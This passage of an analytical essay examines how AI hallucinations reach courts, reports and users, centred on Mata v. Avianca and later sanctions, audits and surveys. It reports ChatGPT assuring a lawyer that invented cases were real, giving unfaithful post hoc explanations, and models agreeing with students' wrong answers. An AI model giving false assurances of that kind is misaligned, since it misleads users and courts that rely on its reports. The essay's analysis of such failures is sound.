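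Lawyers may also be making mistakes that are harder to find. Anyone with a legal database can discover that a case doesn't exist, but showing that a brief misstates a real case takes more work. If newer models invent fewer cases but misstate more real ones, the count of known errors could fall faster than the actual number.

### One case from prompt to penalty

The most complete record, and one of the oldest, is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Judge Castel (2023) reconstructed how a series of precedents invented by ChatGPT reached a federal court in New York.

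Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that sets a two-year limit for such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for "a super search engine".

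Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. It answered that this depended on the law of the country where the lawsuit was filed, then stated that a bankruptcy does pause the time limit, without citing any cases. Schwartz asked for "case law in support", then for specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT generated decisions that didn't exist. In all the prompts that Castel quotes, Schwartz asked for support for one side and never asked whether the argument was right.

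ChatGPT gave its conclusion first and cited the cases only when asked, so the cases were a post hoc explanation. That explanation was almost certainly unfaithful too, because ChatGPT can't have derived the rule from decisions that no court had issued.

Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had never seen the chatbot's answer. He read the brief for flow and grammar but looked up none of the cases, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

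Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. In April, Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz had searched for the main one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it, but he submitted text that ChatGPT had generated, and LoDuca signed again. Schwartz later testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get, and that he "just never thought it could be made up."

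The copies contained errors that should have alerted both men. *Varghese* begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". Schwartz said he had believed it because of the case names, the judges from the right courts and the detailed facts, so he had judged the text by its format, which ChatGPT reproduced well.

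Screenshots that Schwartz gave the court show that he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the other cases it had cited were fake. ChatGPT replied that they were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases.

The screenshots have no dates, and Schwartz gave two accounts of them. In May he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which implied that he had asked before submitting the cases and had been misled by the answer. In June he said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith. The screenshots show that ChatGPT's answer described its invented cases as real, but not that this persuaded Schwartz to file them.

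On 22 June, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision. The penalty was largely for what Schwartz did after he should have stopped believing ChatGPT. Castel wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April. By then Schwartz had good reason to think that the cases didn't exist, and Castel found that he had deliberately avoided checking.

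### Lawyers who knew the risk

In 2023, a lawyer could plausibly claim he didn't know that chatbots invent cases, but later lawyers had less excuse. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer who used Claude to write a brief in a personal injury case. A law clerk noticed invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it, believing it was accurate. The judge found seven quotations that either didn't appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. In May 2026, he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

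Schwartz asked a chatbot whether its citations were real, and the Louisiana lawyer asked one to repair its citations. Both relied on the system that had made the mistake to check it. The Louisiana lawyer's choice is harder to understand, because his clerk had just shown him that the system was unreliable and that a person could catch the errors.

Scientific American describes a lawyer in Alabama who was told that he had cited an invented precedent. He promised that it wouldn't happen again, then cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence. The state's supreme court sanctioned him in April 2026.

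Filing an AI's answer doesn't prove that a lawyer believed it. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, 2026), a government lawyer with 30 years' experience filed a brief with invented quotations attributed to real cases. He testified that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. He said he had meant to check the quotations and "could have sworn" that he had edited the text. If that is true, he used the AI's output without ever judging it correct. That would be reliance in Blanchard and colleagues' sense, but not acceptance in the sense of belief.

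The court rejected his claim that the conduct was unintentional. It reasoned that invented authorities are by now a foreseeable result of using AI for legal analysis, so a lawyer who files its output unchecked is responsible for them. This reasoning does not establish what he believed. His later conduct is easier to judge. He first told the court that he had made a clerical error, and he mentioned AI only when the judge questioned him about the quotations one by one. The court issued only a public reprimand because he had already suffered professionally. The Justice Department had fired him, according to news reports the court cited.

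The court noted that the brief's legal arguments were valid, even though the quotations supporting them were false. The Louisiana judge likewise granted part of the motion he was reviewing. Charlotin told AFP, the news agency behind the Straits Times article, that some lawyers win despite submitting false material generated by AI because they were right on the merits. The errors in these cases didn't necessarily change who won, but they were still material, since a judge who trusted the quotations would have believed something false about earlier rulings.

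### Consultants, journalists, hikers and an engineer

A 2025 report by the consulting firm Deloitte for the Australian government, on the country's system of welfare penalties, cited research papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. After an academic noticed the errors, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. The government department that commissioned the report said the recommendations hadn't changed. That may be right, but the department had a reason to want the report to stand.

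Journalists and authors have also published false quotations produced by AI. According to Scientific American, *The New York Times* reported in May 2026 that *The Future of Truth*, a book on how AI shapes public debate, contained more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations, which its author acknowledged. Axios mentions a reporter covering AI whose employer fired him for publishing invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent. Both men wrote about AI for a living, so they must have known that chatbots make things up. A false quotation matters to the person it is attributed to, even if believing it does readers little harm.

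The role of AI is much less clear in the case of three hikers rescued from Mount Shasta in California in 2026. They planned the climb with Google's Gemini, according to Financial Express, which was relaying a report in the *Chicago Tribune*. The county sheriff claimed that Gemini had recommended much less food and water than they needed. They had expected to reach the summit in eight hours but didn't get there until 7 pm. They tried to descend in the dark and spent the night in a canyon.

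Even if the sheriff is right about the advice, more food and water wouldn't have given the hikers more daylight. They might have been just as late without Gemini, and they could have turned back. We would need to see the conversation to know whether Gemini underestimated what they needed, whether they had described the trip accurately, and whether they ignored a warning from it.

The reported incident at Meta is closer to compound failure because an engineer acted directly on an AI agent's recommendation and exposed data as a result. The incident is evidence for the last two steps, acceptance and building on the error. It does not show how certain the advice sounded, whether the agent gave a reason, or whether the engineer had grounds to trust it.

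The table compares what is known about each step in the main cases.

| | Material error | No warning | Unfaithful explanation | Accepted and built on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Documented | Documented for the claim that the cases were real | Very likely | Documented, though belief is doubtful by April |
| Louisiana brief | Documented | Guessed | Guessed | Documented |
| *Fivehouse* | Documented | Guessed | Guessed | Filed, but perhaps never believed |
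| Deloitte report | Documented, though the recommendations stood | Guessed | Guessed | Published |
| Invented quotations in the book and news story | Documented | Guessed | Guessed | Published |
| Mount Shasta | The sheriff's claim | Guessed | Guessed | Probable |
| Meta | Reported | Guessed | Guessed | Reported |

The two middle columns are nearly empty because people usually publish what they took from the chatbot, not the conversation. Schwartz's case is so informative because he gave the court his prompts and ChatGPT's replies. For the others, it is reasonable to assume that the chatbot didn't mark its inventions as doubtful, because most people would hesitate to publish a quotation they had been warned might be invented. But a person in a hurry may overlook a warning.

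These cases are therefore good evidence that people accept material errors and act on them, but they reveal little about why. They can't show whether confident wording or a false explanation led people to accept the errors.

### What audits count as a problem

In an audit, researchers check every answer they collect, so they know how many were fine and how many weren't. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published an audit of AI answers about the news, which found a significant issue in 45% of them. Some reports incorrectly presented this figure as the share of answers that were wrong.

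Besides accuracy, the reviewers checked whether the sources supported the answer and whether it separated opinion from fact and gave enough context. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Those figures add up to more than the total share of answers with significant problems, so some answers had both.

An assistant can summarize a news story correctly but attribute it to the wrong broadcaster. That matters to the broadcaster and to a reader who wants to check the story, but what the reader learns about the event is still true. The 20% is closer to an error rate, although it includes long answers with only one serious mistake, so the share of statements that were false would be much lower. The share of answers that left a reader with a false belief is unknown, because the reviewers weren't ordinary users deciding what to believe.

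AI "scribes," which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation, can also err by omission. Axios describes a 2026 Yale study in which first-year medical students revised their own notes with the help of AI-generated drafts. The quality of the students' notes generally did not decline, but the AI drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted.

An omission contains no false statement, so it wouldn't count as a hallucination under the strict definition. It can still matter, because a doctor would order different tests for a cough that has lasted three days than for one that has lasted three months. It is also hard to notice in a well-written note. The students had their own notes to compare with the draft, while a busy doctor may have only a memory of the conversation. Two thirds of the students found the drafts helpful as a starting point, and 21% thought the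 tool might make it harder for them to learn to write good notes.

Invented references are easier to audit, since software can look each one up. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text, reported that it had checked more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found about 100 invented citations in some 50 of them, or roughly 1% of the papers. The company benefits from publicity about such errors, but anyone can repeat the search.

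That 1% is a better measure of how common the problem is than Charlotin's 2,334, because its denominator includes papers with nothing wrong. It doesn't measure how much harm the false references did. A false reference may support a paper's main claim or be one of ten in a list nobody reads. The authors may also have pasted it in without forming any belief about it. Reviewers accepted all of these papers, which at least shows that experts often don't look up references.

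### What users notice and why they don't check

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students at one university to describe hallucinations they had seen and how they recognized them. Fifty-eight gave examples, and nearly a quarter of their 87 comments about specific problems concerned wrong or invented sources. Several students said confident answers had seemed right until they tested them, including code that looked correct but didn't work. Others described models that kept returning to the same failed solution or agreed with a student's wrong answer.

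The students made 96 usable comments about how they detect errors. In 54% of these, they relied on their own impression, most often that an answer was illogical or unexpected. In the other 46%, they described some form of checking. Of the comments about checking, 70% involved running the code or consulting outside sources such as lecture slides and textbooks. The other 30%, about one in seven of all comments, involved questioning the same model again, for example by repeating the question, asking for a source or asking how confident it was.

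Repeating a question helps if the answer changes. It fails for the confabulations that Kim and colleagues identified, where the model never gives the right answer. Asking a chatbot whether it made something up can also fail, as Schwartz's experience shows. Relying on impressions has a similar weakness, because it catches only errors that look wrong, and a 60-day deadline doesn't look wrong.

Many of the computer engineering students also described AI as a search engine that makes something up when it can't find the answer in its database. Schwartz had made nearly the same mistake more than two years earlier. The mistake is understandable but risky, because someone who believes this may take a detailed citation as proof that the search succeeded.

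The survey is small, and its percentages are of comments, not students. As in every survey on this subject, respondents could describe only the errors they noticed. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite an analysis of three million app reviews in which hallucinations made up only 1.75% of the complaints about AI errors. That might mean that hallucinations are rare, or that users seldom recognize them and so have no reason to complain.

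Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't necessarily lead people to check its answers. In an experiment described in Scientific American, researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students who read the warning about summaries checked ChatGPT's summaries significantly more often. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and checking remained rare. Some students said they trusted AI with mathematics, and some said the time limit had stopped them from checking. The effect of a warning may therefore depend on the task and on what people already believe about the AI.

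Axios reports on a March 2026 paper about service workers who didn't validate AI-generated content, mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. Axios adds that checking can use up the hours that AI saved, so a worker whose employer rewards speed and never looks for mistakes has little reason to check.

If that is the main cause, employers could do more by checking a sample of the work themselves than by sending another warning about hallucinations. But the court cases suggest that checking wouldn't be enough for everyone, since some lawyers file citations they haven't read even though their opponents have every reason to examine them.

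### The missing denominator

To turn Charlotin's total into a rate, we would need to know how many filings included AI-generated research and how many of those were free of errors. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, gives a rough estimate of one in 41,000 by dividing about 955 documented US cases by the about 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023.

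That figure has the wrong denominator, because most of those cases probably involved no AI. The numerator is also too low, as Clio acknowledges, because it includes only errors that somebody caught. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026), a post on a blog by law professors, gives three reasons why the database misses cases: many fabrications go unnoticed, courts don't mention all the ones that people notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose decisions seldom appear in searchable databases.

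A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. Clio estimates that about 200 million documents were filed in those 40 million cases. If one in 20 of them, or 10 million, contained research by a chatbot, the 955 documented cases would be about one in 10,000 of those. If courts had also documented only one in 50 of the filings with false material, the true rate would be about one in 200. Neither assumption is far-fetched, and together they change Clio's answer by a factor of about 200.

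Charlotin says he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". He may be right about invented citations that reach a judge, but his database can't show how often AI misleads lawyers, let alone people who ask about deadlines and never go to court.

For the same reason, comparing fields by their number of known incidents can be misleading. Suppose people in one profession accept 1,000 material errors a year and half come to light, while people in another accept 10,000 and 1% come to light. There would be 500 known incidents in the first profession and 100 in the second, even though the second had ten times as many errors. Law is probably more like the first, because opponents and judges can catch errors and rulings are published. Small-business planning is more like the second.

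Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two independent lists. If one list has 100 cases, another has 60 and they share 50, the usual estimate of the total is 100 × 60 / 50, or 120. Researchers could try this for the United Kingdom, where Charlotin's and Lee's lists overlap. But both lists presumably depend heavily on published decisions, so the estimate would still leave out most errors that no court had mentioned.

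A better method would be to look up every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained. That would give the share of filings with invented material. We would still learn little about AI's role unless the lawyers disclosed whether they had used it, since people also misquote cases without AI.

Unnoticed errors may also affect how much people trust AI. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that users who never find out the truth have no reason to question the tool. If Marta had been given a wrong deadline but met the real one by chance, she would count the answer as a success. Her experience would be as biased as the court records, but in the AI's favor, because she would see mostly answers that seemed fine, while courts see mostly failures.

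None of these records shows what the user would have done without AI. Experiments such as Shaw and Nave's include a group that works alone, but these cases have no such comparison. With only his firm's research service, Schwartz might have found a genuine precedent, filed a weak argument without one, or told Mata that the claim was too late. Mata could have lost whichever he did. The lawyer in *Fivehouse* might have asked for more time, which would have been better.

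The question is hardest for people without lawyers, who make up most of Charlotin's cases. Without a chatbot, some of them might have filed nothing and lost by default, so even a flawed brief could be an improvement. Others might have gone to a legal aid clinic or read the court's own instructions, and for them the chatbot replaced something more reliable. Marta belongs to this second group, because without the chatbot she would probably have looked at the notice.
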